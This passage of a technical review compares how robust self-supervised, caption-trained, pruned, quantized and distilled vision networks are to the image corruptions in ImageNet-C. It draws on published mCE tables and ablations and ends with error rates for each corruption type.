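iBOT adds masking to self-distillation. The student sees an image with some patches hidden, the teacher sees all of it, and the student has to predict the teacher's output for the hidden patches. DINOv2 combines the DINO and iBOT losses with a third term, KoLeo, which spreads the image vectors apart. When Oquab and colleagues removed the masking loss, clean accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, while a score for labelling every pixel fell from 47.1 to 44.2. Removing KoLeo also cost 0.5 points of clean accuracy, and 2.2 points on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. They did not run these ablations on ImageNet-C.

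### Linear probes at 224 pixels

Oquab and colleagues compared several of these methods by training a linear probe on each frozen network. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. The last column uses the trend line from Taori and colleagues and again estimates corruption accuracy from mCE.

| Network | Training task | Pretraining images | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Effective robustness (points) |
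|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-H/14 | masked pixels | ImageNet-1k | 76.6 | 61.4 | +6 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | self-distillation | ImageNet-1k | not listed | 56.6 | – |
| iBOT ViT-L/16 | self-distillation and masking | ImageNet-22k | 82.3 | 43.9 | +7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | captions | LAION-2B | 86.2 | 45.3 | −3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | self-distillation and masking | 142 million selected images | 86.5 | 28.2 | +9 |

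OpenCLIP and DINOv2 have nearly the same clean accuracy, but DINOv2's mCE is 17.1 lower, equivalent to about 13 points of corruption accuracy. DINOv2 also has a smaller network and learned from far fewer images. However, OpenCLIP is nine points more accurate on artistic renditions and four points more on sketches. Captions probably help there because people use the same words for a drawing of a dog and a photograph of one.

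Higher clean accuracy explains the gap between iBOT and DINOv2. DINOv2's ViT-L has about as many parameters as iBOT's, but its mCE is 31.5, which is 12.4 lower. This corresponds to about ten points of corruption accuracy, the same gain that the trend line predicts from the rise in clean accuracy from 82.3% to 86.3%. Oquab and colleagues improved iBOT's recipe, trained on more images and distilled the ViT-L from a larger network. Together these changes raised clean and corruption accuracy but left effective robustness about the same.

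MAE has the worst mCE in the table but also by far the lowest clean accuracy. A standard network with the same clean accuracy (76.6%) would classify about 46% of corrupted images correctly, while MAE classifies about 52% correctly. MAE does not depend on blurred or recoloured views, so training on those corruptions cannot be the only source of effective robustness in self-supervised networks.

### Masked models after fine-tuning

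A linear probe can only draw flat boundaries between classes. Suppose a network has two features, and an image shows a cat whenever they have the same sign. The features together identify every cat, but no weighted sum of them does. Fine-tuning can rearrange such features, whereas linear probing leaves them fixed.

Masked models are especially likely to have this problem, because filling in patches does not require images of the same class to have similar vectors. Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images, tests directly for this similarity. In the tests by Oquab and colleagues, MAE's ViT-H reached only 49.4% clean accuracy with nearest neighbours and 76.6% with a linear probe, while DINOv2's ViT-g reached 83.5% and 86.5%. Fine-tuning the ViT-g raised its clean accuracy by only two points, to 88.5%, so a linear probe captures most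 of what DINOv2 has learned. A ranking by linear probe therefore favours self-distillation over masking.

Wang and colleagues tested a fine-tuned BEiTv2. The table compares it with two other fine-tuned ViTs that also have 304 million parameters. "Ten other types" refers to the corruptions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-3DCC is the corruption set that uses scene depth.

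| ViT-L pretrained on | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ten other types | mCE, ImageNet-3DCC | Effective robustness on ImageNet-C (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| masked patches (BEiTv2) | 87.4 | 28.6 | 25.5 | 33.5 | +7 |
| captions (OpenAI's CLIP) | 87.6 | 38.7 | 35.2 | 41.4 | −1 |
| ImageNet-21k labels | 84.4 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 45.3 | +6 |

BEiTv2 and CLIP have almost the same clean accuracy, but BEiTv2's mCE is about ten points lower on ImageNet-C and on the ten other corruption types, and eight points lower on ImageNet-3DCC. Training on the ImageNet-C corruptions would not produce an equally large lead on other kinds of corruption.

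The comparison with the label-trained ViT is less favourable to masking. BEiTv2 is 9.1 points more accurate on corrupted images, but a gain of about eight points would be expected from its higher clean accuracy. Masked pretraining therefore seems to improve the classifier without adding much more effective robustness than label training does for a ViT of this size.

BEiTv2 also learned indirectly from captions, because the codes it predicts come from a separate network trained to reproduce CLIP's features. Its higher score would be surprising if captions harmed robustness, so CLIP's lower score more likely comes from its own training task or from fine-tuning.

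### The DINOv3 comparison

In August 2025, *DINOv3* compared Meta's newest self-supervised network with larger and more recent competitors. All the linear probes used inputs of 448 or 512 pixels, so the scores are not comparable with those at 224 pixels.

The networks trained with text are Perception Encoder (also from Meta), SigLIP 2, EVA-CLIP and AIMv2, which learns to predict both pixels and text. Web-DINO and Franca are other teams' attempts to scale up or reproduce DINOv2's approach. AM-RADIO learned from the teacher networks DINOv2, CLIP and SAM (a network for outlining objects). ViT-g has about one billion parameters and ViT-G has about two billion.

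| Network | ViT size | Training signal | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | G/14 | captions | 89.3 | 22.7 | +6 |
| SigLIP 2 | g/16 | captions | 89.1 | 30.0 | +1 |
| DINOv3 | 7B/16 | images only | 88.4 | 19.6 | +11 |
| AM-RADIO v2.5 | g/14 | three teachers | 88.0 | 27.1 | +6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 18B/14 | captions | 87.9 | 33.0 | +2 |
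| AIMv2 | 3B/14 | pixels and text | 87.9 | 29.5 | +5 |
| DINOv2 | g/14 | images only | 87.3 | 24.1 | +11 |
| Web-DINO | 7B/14 | images only | 85.9 | 31.2 | +9 |
| Franca | g/14 | images only | 84.8 | 40.0 | +5 |

DINOv3 has the lowest mCE, although Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 are both more accurate on clean images. Its mCE is 3.1 lower than Perception Encoder's, which corresponds to about 2.4 points of corruption accuracy. EVA-CLIP and AM-RADIO are within 0.1 points in clean accuracy but differ by 5.9 in mCE. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 both learned from captions and differ by 0.2 points in clean accuracy, but their mCEs are 7.3 apart.

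*DINOv3* lists clean scores but no ImageNet-C scores for three very large supervised ViTs, including one with 22 billion parameters. The table therefore cannot show whether a supervised network of similar size would be as robust.

### Size, images or training task

Model size explains little of this ranking. EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters but a worse mCE than every network in the table except Franca. Web-DINO has about six times as many parameters as DINOv2, but its mCE is 7.1 higher. Size helps when everything else is the same, as seen in the results for the smaller DINOv2 networks.

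The choice of images probably matters more. Oquab and colleagues started from 1.2 billion web images and kept those that resembled images in existing research datasets. Their final 142 million images consist of ImageNet-22k, 57 million web images similar to it, 41 million similar to ImageNet-1k, and smaller sets. About 79% of the collection is from ImageNet or was chosen to resemble it, which should help on a test made from ImageNet images.

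To measure the benefit, they trained the same ViT-g on different collections for the same number of steps:

| Pretraining images | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 142 million random web images | 83.3 | 59.4 |
| 142 million selected images | 85.8 | 73.9 |
| ImageNet-22k | 85.9 | 73.5 |
| ImageNet-22k without the ImageNet-1k classes | 85.3 | 70.3 |

Selecting the pretraining images raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points and accuracy on hard photographs by 14.5 points. Leaving out the exact test classes lowered accuracy by much less, so the network's ability to recognise a class did not depend just on having seen it during pretraining.

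The DINOv3 team selected images on a larger scale, grouping 17 billion Instagram pictures by similarity and sampling evenly from the groups. This gave 1.7 billion images in which common subjects do not crowd out rare ones. The team then added research datasets and web images similar to them. One training batch in ten contains only ImageNet-1k pictures, without their labels. In a shorter trial run, this mixture gave 87.2% clean accuracy, compared with 84.8% for unselected images. The 2.4-point gain is almost as large as the gap between DINOv3 and Web-DINO, a model of about the same size that was trained on a similar task without this image selection.

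Those two networks differ by nine points in corruption accuracy, and better clean accuracy accounts for about seven of them. It accounts for only about half of the 12.6-point gap between the same-size DINOv2 and Franca models, so image selection may also affect robustness directly. ImageNet-C scores for the data ablations in the two Meta papers would settle the question, but neither paper reports them.

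There is still some evidence that the training task matters. The networks trained on images alone have 5 to 11 points of effective robustness, compared with 1 to 6 for those trained with text. This advantage is largely confined to corruptions. DINOv2 has a better mCE than SigLIP 2 (24.1 against 30.0), but it correctly classifies only 66.4% of ObjectNet's photographs of oddly placed objects, compared with 78.6% for SigLIP 2. Similarly, DINOv3 beats Perception Encoder on ImageNet-C but loses to it on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and artistic renditions.

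Self-distillation's advantage is limited to corrupted images, whereas generally better features should also help on unusual photographs. This fits the idea that training on blurred and recoloured views teaches a network to ignore blur and colour changes in particular. Scores for individual corruption types would test this, because the lead should be larger on blur, brightness and contrast than on snow or elastic transformation, but both Oquab and colleagues and *DINOv3* report only the average.

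DINOv3's low mCE is probably not due to Gram anchoring, its main new training technique. During long training runs, the patch vectors lose their link to particular places in the image, which hurts tasks such as outlining objects. Gram anchoring keeps the similarities between all pairs of patch vectors in an image close to those from an earlier version of the network, while letting the vectors themselves change. It greatly improved results on outlining tasks but had only a mild effect on most whole-image tests.

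### Tests by outside researchers

Meta developed DINOv2 and DINOv3 and also ran all the linear probes above. Oquab and colleagues checked that their clean scores for the caption-trained networks matched the published ones, which makes it less likely that their setup put competitors at a disadvantage. For each network, they trained 52 versions of the probe and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the ImageNet validation images. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of those same images, so the selection was not independent of the test, though every network had the same advantage. Differences between probes can change accuracy by about half a point. For example, at 448 pixels, DINOv2's ViT-g has 86.7% clean accuracy in its own paper and 87.3% in *DINOv3*.

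In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Duke University and Ant Group independently tested two DINOv2 networks and four of OpenAI's CLIP networks. They measured how far the vector a network produces for an image moves when the image changes. They applied nine changes, including JPEG compression, fog, Gaussian noise and glass blur, each at five evenly spaced strengths. All vectors have length 1, and the score is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the vectors of every version of the image. For two versions with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the vectors are 0.63 apart and the radius is 0.32. A radius of 0 means the vector did not move, and 1 is the worst possible score.

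Liu and colleagues concluded that all six networks are generally not robust, because their vectors often spread widely. Average accuracy on the changed images varied roughly linearly with the radius of this spread, so the radius predicts errors. CLIP's ViTs were more robust than its ResNets of similar size on every change and every dataset. Glass blur lowered the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

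This is consistent with DINOv2's good ImageNet-C score. The radius depends on the worst of the five strengths, while mCE averages over severities. A vector can also move some distance without crossing into another class. The radius does not account for how far apart a network places different classes, and a network that spreads its classes widely can tolerate a larger radius. DINOv2's KoLeo loss is designed to spread vectors, so its radius is hard to compare directly with CLIP's.

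Work on restoring damaged images gives more favourable evidence. *Align & Invert* (Sfountouris, Daras and Giampouras, 2025) guides an image generator towards the features of the clean image. It approximates these first with DINOv2's features of the blurred or low-resolution version, and later with those of the partly restored image. The method improved restoration, and DINOv2 worked consistently better than CLIP. This suggests that DINOv2's features change little under blur. However, DINO-style training itself uses blur, and good features for restoration do not guarantee correct labels.

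## Pruning, quantization and distillation

The networks with the lowest corruption error have hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, too many for most phones and cameras. Engineers therefore compress networks, usually as far as they can without losing clean accuracy. Compression can still reduce accuracy on noisy images, by an amount that depends on the method.

### Three ways to compress a network

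Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Suppose a unit has the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.02 and receives the inputs 1, 2, 1 and 3, so its output is 1.14. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. At 50% sparsity, where half of the weights are removed, 0.9 and 0.4 remain and the output becomes 1.30. More training then adjusts the remaining weights. Removing whole filters instead of single weights makes the network run faster on ordinary hardware, but it lowers accuracy more.

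Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits than the usual 32. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.7 and 0.7. With 8 bits, each weight is rounded to one of 255 evenly spaced values in that range, so 0.34 becomes 0.342. With 4 bits there are 15 values, and 0.34 becomes 0.3. With 2 bits only −0.7, 0 and 0.7 are left, and it becomes 0. Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a finished network, while other methods include the rounding in training.

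Distillation trains a small student network to imitate a teacher. For example, a teacher might give a picture of a wolf the probabilities 0.80 for wolf, 0.19 for husky and 0.01 for bus. One student gives 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and another matches the teacher exactly. Both students have a loss of 0.22 against the correct label, wolf. Against the teacher's probabilities, their losses are 0.64 and 0.54, so the first student also learns that a wolf looks more like a husky than like a bus.

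### Losses from magnitude pruning

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) gradually pruned ResNet-50 to between 30% and 90% sparsity while training it on ImageNet. They reported accuracy on 12 of the ImageNet-C corruption types, and the averages below come from those figures.

| | Unpruned | 70% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
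| Three kinds of noise (%) | 43.8 | 39.9 | 29.7 |
| Nine other corruptions (%) | 52.9 | 50.8 | 47.8 |
| All 12 corruptions (%) | 50.6 | 48.1 | 43.3 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning greatly amplifies a network's sensitivity to corruptions, but the pruned networks are about as robust as their clean accuracy predicts. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points at 70% sparsity and 4.1 points at 90%. For those losses, the trend line from Taori and colleagues predicts drops of about 3 and 7 points in corruption accuracy, and the actual drops were 2.5 and 7.3.

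At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 14 points on noise but by 5 on the other corruptions, a large difference that the average hides. The most quoted figure from this study, a 40% loss, is relative. The text gives this figure for shot noise, but the results table shows it for impulse noise, where accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.3%.

Pruned networks are probably weaker on noise because they have fewer weights to average over. A filter with four weights of 0.25 halves the standard deviation of independent pixel noise. If pruning removes two of the weights and training raises the others to 0.5, the filter responds to a uniform area as before, but it reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 71% of its original value. Hooker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

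They also looked for ordinary test photographs that the pruned and unpruned networks usually label differently. At 90% sparsity, these made up about 10% of the ImageNet test images. Even the unpruned network classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% of the rest. Volunteers found that these photographs more often showed several objects or had doubtful labels. Blur, pixelation and similar defects were no more common among them (13.7%) than among other photographs (14.4%).

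### Prune potential

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) controlled for clean accuracy more directly in *Lost in Pruning*. They defined a network's prune potential as the highest sparsity at which its accuracy stays within half a point of the unpruned network's, and they calculated it on clean images and on each corruption type at severity 3. If the potential is lower for a corruption type than for clean images, a network pruned to its clean-image limit has lost more than half a point of accuracy on that corruption.

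Their procedure trains a network fully, removes the smallest weights, repeats the full training schedule with the remaining weights, and prunes again. The table shows the results for pruning individual weights.

| Network | Training data | Prune potential, clean images (%) | Prune potential, corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 |
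| Wide ResNet-16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 |

ResNet-18 can lose 86% of its weights without a noticeable change in accuracy on clean images, but only 64%, on average, if it has to keep its accuracy on corrupted images. Noise again had the largest effect. On Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, almost any pruning lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by more than half a point. On JPEG-compressed images, accuracy changed with sparsity much as it did on clean images.

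Losing half a point of accuracy is enough to lower prune potential a lot, so this measure can make a small loss look dramatic. The same paper also measured how much more accuracy a pruned network loses under corruption than its unpruned parent does. For ResNet-20, this extra loss reached about two points with weight pruning and three with filter pruning. These losses are real but similar in size to the differences between ordinary networks of equal clean accuracy.

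When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine corruption types in training and retraining and tested on the others, they recovered much of the lost prune potential. ResNet-20's prune potential was still much lower on some of the test corruptions, or varied widely between runs. The training and test corruptions came from the same four groups, so the researchers expect less benefit on other kinds of corruption.

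### Sparse networks that beat dense ones

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argue that these losses come from unsuitable pruning methods. They compared six methods on five VGG and ResNet-style networks, at five sparsity levels from 50% to 95%, and trained every combination five times on CIFAR-10. The methods fall into three groups:

- Traditional pruning removes weights once after training, or gradually during training as Hooker and colleagues did.
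- Rewinding trains the network fully, prunes it, and goes back to an earlier point before training again. One version resets both the remaining weights and the learning-rate schedule, and the other resets only the schedule. The first comes from the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that a dense network contains small subnetworks that can be trained on their own to similar accuracy.
- Initialization-based pruning never trains the weights. It starts from random weights and uses the training images to find which ones to remove. One of the two versions also reduces every remaining weight to one of two values.

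Traditional pruning lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, especially at high sparsity. Rewinding moderately improved both clean and corruption accuracy, so higher clean accuracy may explain part of the gain in corruption accuracy. Initialization-based pruning gave the largest gains on corrupted images, and clean accuracy cannot explain them because they appeared even where clean accuracy was slightly below the dense network's. These methods worked best at high sparsity when the original network was large.

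Diffenderfer and colleagues added waves of a single spatial frequency to the test images to check whether the result depended on the choice of corruptions. At 80% sparsity, initialization-based pruning lowered the error at nearly every frequency, by up to 50 points. Traditional pruning raised it by up to 10 points at some frequencies.

They also combined several sparse networks into an ensemble that reached 96.8% clean accuracy and 92.75% on CIFAR-10-C, a record at the time. This result is weaker evidence about pruning, because they trained some members on images with Gaussian noise, which is also one of the test corruptions.

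Dynamic sparse training starts with a sparse network and keeps changing its connections, whereas the methods in the studies above prune a dense network or choose weights from one. At regular intervals it removes the weakest weights and adds new ones, either at random or where the gradient is largest. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao et al., 2024) compared several versions with ordinary training. A ResNet-34 with half its weights missing beat its dense counterpart on 18 of 19 corruption types in CIFAR-100-C. Sparsity between 30% and 70% generally improved robustness on CIFAR-100-C and Tiny ImageNet-C.

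Wu and colleagues' main ImageNet comparison was between a ResNet-50 with only 10% sparsity and a dense network with 38.4% corruption accuracy. The sparse network's gains were largest on noise, with a relative improvement of almost 25% for Gaussian and impulse noise at severity 5. A relative improvement of 25% would raise an accuracy of 8% to 10%. The sparse network keeps 90% of its weights, so the method is closer to regularization than to compression, which is also how Wu and colleagues describe it. Their analysis suggests that changing the connections leads a network to rely more on low frequencies and less on fine detail.

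### Why the pruning studies disagree

Diffenderfer and colleagues' explanation, that differences in pruning method matter, fits Hooker's results, since gradual magnitude pruning also did badly in Diffenderfer's tests. It fits Liebenwein's results less well. Liebenwein's team repeated the full training schedule after each round of pruning while keeping the remaining weights, which is nearly the same as the second kind of rewinding that Diffenderfer's team found helpful. Both teams also removed the smallest weights across the whole network and tested on CIFAR-10-C.

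Differences in scoring probably explain part of the remaining conflict. Diffenderfer and colleagues averaged accuracy over all corruption types, so an improvement on blur can offset a loss on noise. Liebenwein and colleagues measured the sparsity at which a network first loses half a point of accuracy on each type separately, regardless of improvements on the others.

Network size relative to the task also matters. Wide ResNet-16-8 had almost the same prune potential on clean and corrupted images, while the much smaller ResNet-20 had 18 points less on corrupted images. VGG16 is a counterexample, since it also has many spare weights but lost 17 points. Hooker and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and leaves fewer weights to spare. The evidence in favor of networks with 50% sparsity or more comes from CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet. Neither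 Diffenderfer's CIFAR-10 results nor Wu's 10% result shows that a ResNet-50 on ImageNet can become more robust when most of its weights are removed.

The results of Hooker and Liebenwein are more relevant to shrinking an already trained network. At 70% sparsity, Hooker's ResNet-50 lost an average of only 2.5 points on corrupted images, but about 4 points on noise.

### Quantization by bit width and corruption type

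*RobustMQ* (2023) tested quantized networks on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and reports that they are more vulnerable than the 32-bit originals, even when clean accuracy is similar. For ResNet-50, robustness generally rose with the number of bits from 2 to 8. Quantized ResNet-50s were also more robust than quantized ResNet-18s, so size still helped after quantization.

An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (2023), found that networks with fewer bits were less robust than the originals to common corruptions, especially impulse noise, but more robust to adversarial attacks. They were also sensitive to the image resizing method, particularly nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies pixels without averaging them.

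Clipping may be one reason impulse noise stands out. Quantization applies to a network's activations as well as its weights, and engineers often set the allowed activation range from a few clean images. If that range is 0 to 4, the network clips a value of 6 to 4. Impulse noise turns some pixels fully black or white, so it should push more activations out of range than fog or blur does. Neither benchmark isolates this effect.

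Rounding to 8 bits after training lowers clean accuracy only slightly. Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.7% before quantization, 76.65% with 16-bit weights, and 76.1% and 76.5% in two 8-bit versions. They ran their corruption tests only on pruned networks. If the 8-bit networks stayed on the trend line, they would lose about one point of corruption accuracy or less, though *RobustMQ* suggests that the true loss is somewhat larger. In Hooker and colleagues' tests, the better 8-bit version significantly changed the relative accuracy of 119 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 637 for pruning to 90% sparsity.

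Few studies of compressed foundation models measure corruption robustness. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared two models that answer questions about images, a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and a 16-bit SmolVLM2 (500 million parameters). Both lost three points of accuracy under a Gaussian blur of roughly severity 2. The test used 100 images on which both models had first answered correctly, so three points are three images, and the difference between the models was not significant. In a further test, Erol found that the 4-bit rounding itself added three points of sensitivity to blur, which is also too few images to be sure of the effect.

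Erol also describes work by Bouguerra and colleagues, who found that quantizing CLIP networks always affected their reliability, including their robustness to shifted images. The effect depended on the pretraining data and the quantization method. Results for one CLIP network may therefore not carry over to another, so an 8-bit CLIP network needs its own corruption test.

### The distilled BiT-50

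Wang and colleagues argue that distillation passes on robustness better than fine-tuning does. Their main evidence is a comparison of two BiT-50 networks, each the size of an ordinary ResNet-50 (26 million parameters). One was distilled from a larger BiT-152 teacher pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while the other was itself pretrained on that dataset and then fine-tuned. The table also includes the larger fine-tuned BiTs and three networks with about the same clean accuracy as the distilled one. The last column uses Taori and colleagues' trend line.

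| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | mCE | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-50, distilled | 26 | 82.8 | 58.5 | 52.8 | −1 |
| BiT-50, fine-tuned | 26 | 73.6 | 47.3 | 70.6 | +7 |
| BiT-101, fine-tuned | 45 | 76.0 | 50.1 | 63.5 | +6 |
| BiT-152, fine-tuned | 937 | 78.3 | 53.7 | 58.9 | +5 |
| EdgeNeXt-B | 19 | 83.0 | 58.1 | 53.2 | −1 |
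| ResNet-152 | 60 | 82.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 | −3 |
| Swin-S | 50 | 83.1 | 60.4 | 50.5 | +1 |

The distilled BiT-50 has a much better mCE than the fine-tuned one, and also beats the BiT-152 with 37 times as many parameters. It is also 9.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned network on clean images. For that difference, the trend line predicts a 19-point gap in corruption accuracy, but the actual gap is 11 points, so the fine-tuned network has higher effective robustness. The distilled network does about as well on corrupted images as EdgeNeXt-B, which has similar clean accuracy and fewer parameters.

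The fine-tuned networks are also weak baselines. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' BiT ResNet-50, pretrained on the same dataset, reached 80.1% clean accuracy, probably in large part because its input images were larger. It lies close to the trend line.

The pair therefore shows that distillation can produce a very good small classifier, but not that it transfers robustness beyond what comes with clean accuracy. Testing that would require comparing a distilled and a fine-tuned network with the same architecture, input size and clean accuracy.

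### Students of foundation models

*Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces Proteus, a method that distils DINOv2 into smaller networks using only the 1.2 million ImageNet-1k training images, without labels. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's CLS token, its patch vectors, and its vectors for patches hidden from the student. The paper compares Proteus with DeiT networks distilled from RegNetY, a convolutional network trained with labels. Corruption accuracy is again estimated from mCE.

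| Student size | Teacher | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Corruption accuracy (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | RegNetY | 74.5 | 67.4 | 47 |
| ViT-Ti | DINOv2 ViT-S | 75.2 | 67.3 | 47 |
| ViT-S | RegNetY | 81.2 | 54.6 | 57 |
| ViT-S | DINOv2 ViT-B | 81.8 | 50.5 | 60 |
| ViT-B | RegNetY | 83.4 | 46.1 | 64 |
| ViT-B | DINOv2 ViT-L | 84.9 | 38.6 | 70 |

At the tiny size, the DINOv2 teacher made no difference to mCE. At the small and base sizes, corruption accuracy rose by about 3 and 6 points, and clean accuracy explains 1.4 and 3.7 of those points. The remaining two points or so at each size are the best evidence here that a robust teacher can pass on more than clean accuracy. However, they may also reflect differences in patch size between the two kinds of student (14 and 16 pixels), or the fact that the DINOv2 teacher gets larger with the student.

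Zhang and colleagues' small and base students also have a lower mCE than Meta's distilled DINOv2 networks of those sizes, which score 54.4 and 42.7. A student can apparently get most of the teacher's robustness from ordinary ImageNet images. However, ImageNet-C consists of corrupted ImageNet images, so students trained on ImageNet have an advantage on this test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge such an advantage for clean accuracy.

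In an earlier version of the method, matching features instead of labels lowered a ViT-S's accuracy on ImageNet but raised its average accuracy on 12 other datasets. Learning from both the labels and the teacher's predicted classes gave 82.8% on ImageNet and 78.7% on the other datasets, while matching only the teacher's CLS token gave 81.7% and 85.3%. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, so the teacher can be a network trained on captions.

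### BIRD

In the methods above, student and teacher usually receive the same kind of images. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) transfers robustness from a teacher that learned a different and simpler task. It first trains a small teacher on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. A student already trained on a harder dataset then continues training on its own clean images. Its loss adds to the usual classification loss a penalty when its internal representations are organized differently from the teacher's.

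The penalty is one minus a similarity score called centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of images, let $U$ contain the teacher's vectors and $V$ the student's, with one row per image. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert V^\top U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U^\top U\rVert_F\,\lVert V^\top V\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. (The paper also squares the norms in the denominator, probably a misprint, since identical representations would then not score 1.) CKA compares which images each network places close together, so the two networks can have vectors of different lengths. Suppose the teacher gives two pictures of dogs the same vector and a bus a vector at right angles to it. A student that does the same scores 1, while one that places all three at right angles scores 0.77, if one skips the usual step of centring the vectors.

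Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested on clean images and on four corruption types the teacher was not trained on: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The table averages their results over three student architectures. "Learning without forgetting" is the strongest competing method on average.

| Teacher's data → student's data | No transfer (%) | Learning without forgetting (%) | BIRD (%) |
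|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 52.6 | 54.9 | 57.1 |
| CIFAR-10 → Tiny ImageNet | 21.3 | 22.3 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-100 → Tiny ImageNet | 21.3 | 24.6 | 25.7 |

BIRD's gains of three to four and a half points did not come from better clean accuracy, which sometimes fell slightly. The gains are modest, closing between 16% and 33% of the gap to a student trained directly on corrupted images, which sets the upper limit. The paper reports a gain of up to 16% over the next best method, but that figure matches the comparison with an untreated student. The largest relative gain over the next best method in these results is 13%.

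The four test corruptions also closely resemble some of the 15 used to train the teacher. Speckle noise is similar to the other kinds of noise, and Gaussian blur is similar to defocus blur. BIRD therefore passes on the effect of training with corrupted images, so the student doesn't have to train on them itself. This is useful when a team has a robust small network but no suitable corrupted data for a larger one. A MobileNetV2 teacher trained on CIFAR-10 closed 22% of the gap for a ResNet-152 that was 25 times its size.

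In every setting and for every type of corruption, BIRD outperformed a method that makes the student copy the teacher's activations at the same layers. Across more than 400 teacher-student pairs, three properties of the teacher explained up to 85% of the variation in how well the transfer worked: how useful its representations are for the student's task, how well they support robustness, and how much they add to what the student has already learned. All of these experiments used small images, so they don't show whether BIRD would improve a network that already has large-scale pretraining.

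## Corruption types that stay hard for large models

mCE is an average over 15 corruption types, so a good score can hide a type on which a network still fails often. Published scores for single types show that large networks have improved on all 15, but they still misclassify about half of the images behind frosted glass. The scores need some care, because CE is a poor guide to which types are hardest.

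### From CE to error rates

A 2023 comparison of 18 networks lists the CE for every corruption type. It includes a ResNet-152 and two versions of ConvNeXt-L, one apparently trained on ImageNet alone and the other pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The ResNet-152's CE averages 56.7. Wang and colleagues list 57.0 for a ResNet-152 without extra pretraining data, so the one in the 2023 comparison most likely had none either.

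The ResNet-152 misclassifies about 45% of images under both elastic transformation and Gaussian noise, even though its CE is much higher on elastic transformation (70.3) than on Gaussian noise (50.8). The CEs differ because CE is a model's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, and AlexNet misclassifies 64.6% of the elastic images and 88.6% of the noisy ones. Multiplying each CE by AlexNet's error gives the ResNet-152's error, 0.703 × 64.6% ≈ 45% and 0.508 × 88.6% ≈ 45%. The table applies this conversion to all the corruption types and orders them by the ResNet-152's error.

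| Corruption type | ResNet-152 CE (rank) | ResNet-152 error (%) | ConvNeXt-L error, ImageNet only (%) | ConvNeXt-L error, ImageNet-21k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 79.3 (1) | 66 | 59 | 52 |
| Zoom blur | 66.3 (3) | 53 | 44 | 38 |
| Defocus blur | 61.9 (4) | 51 | 46 | 37 |
| Snow | 56.0 (8) | 49 | 37 | 35 |
| Frost | 58.6 (6) | 48 | 35 | 35 |
| Impulse noise | 51.9 (11) | 48 | 33 | 31 |
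| Motion blur | 59.7 (5) | 47 | 38 | 33 |
| Shot noise | 52.4 (10) | 47 | 35 | 32 |
| Elastic transformation | 70.3 (2) | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.8 (12) | 45 | 33 | 31 |
| Pixelation | 54.0 (9) | 39 | 34 | 24 |
| Fog | 45.5 (13) | 37 | 34 | 28 |
| Contrast | 42.2 (15) | 36 | 29 | 29 |
| JPEG compression | 56.8 (7) | 34 | 30 | 25 |
| Brightness | 44.7 (14) | 25 | 22 | 20 |

Glass blur is the hardest corruption by both CE and error. It causes the most errors in 17 of the 18 networks. The exception, CvT-21, scores worse than AlexNet on all four kinds of blur, which suggests a fault in its test. The lowest error on glass blur is still 44%, from a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Elastic transformation ranks second by CE but ninth by error, and JPEG compression ranks seventh by CE but fourteenth by error. Impulse noise ranks higher by error, at sixth, than by CE, at eleventh.

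Error rates also depend on how strong Hendrycks and Dietterich made each corruption. Severity 3 of glass blur is not necessarily as strong as severity 3 of fog, so "hard" here means hard at the benchmark's settings.

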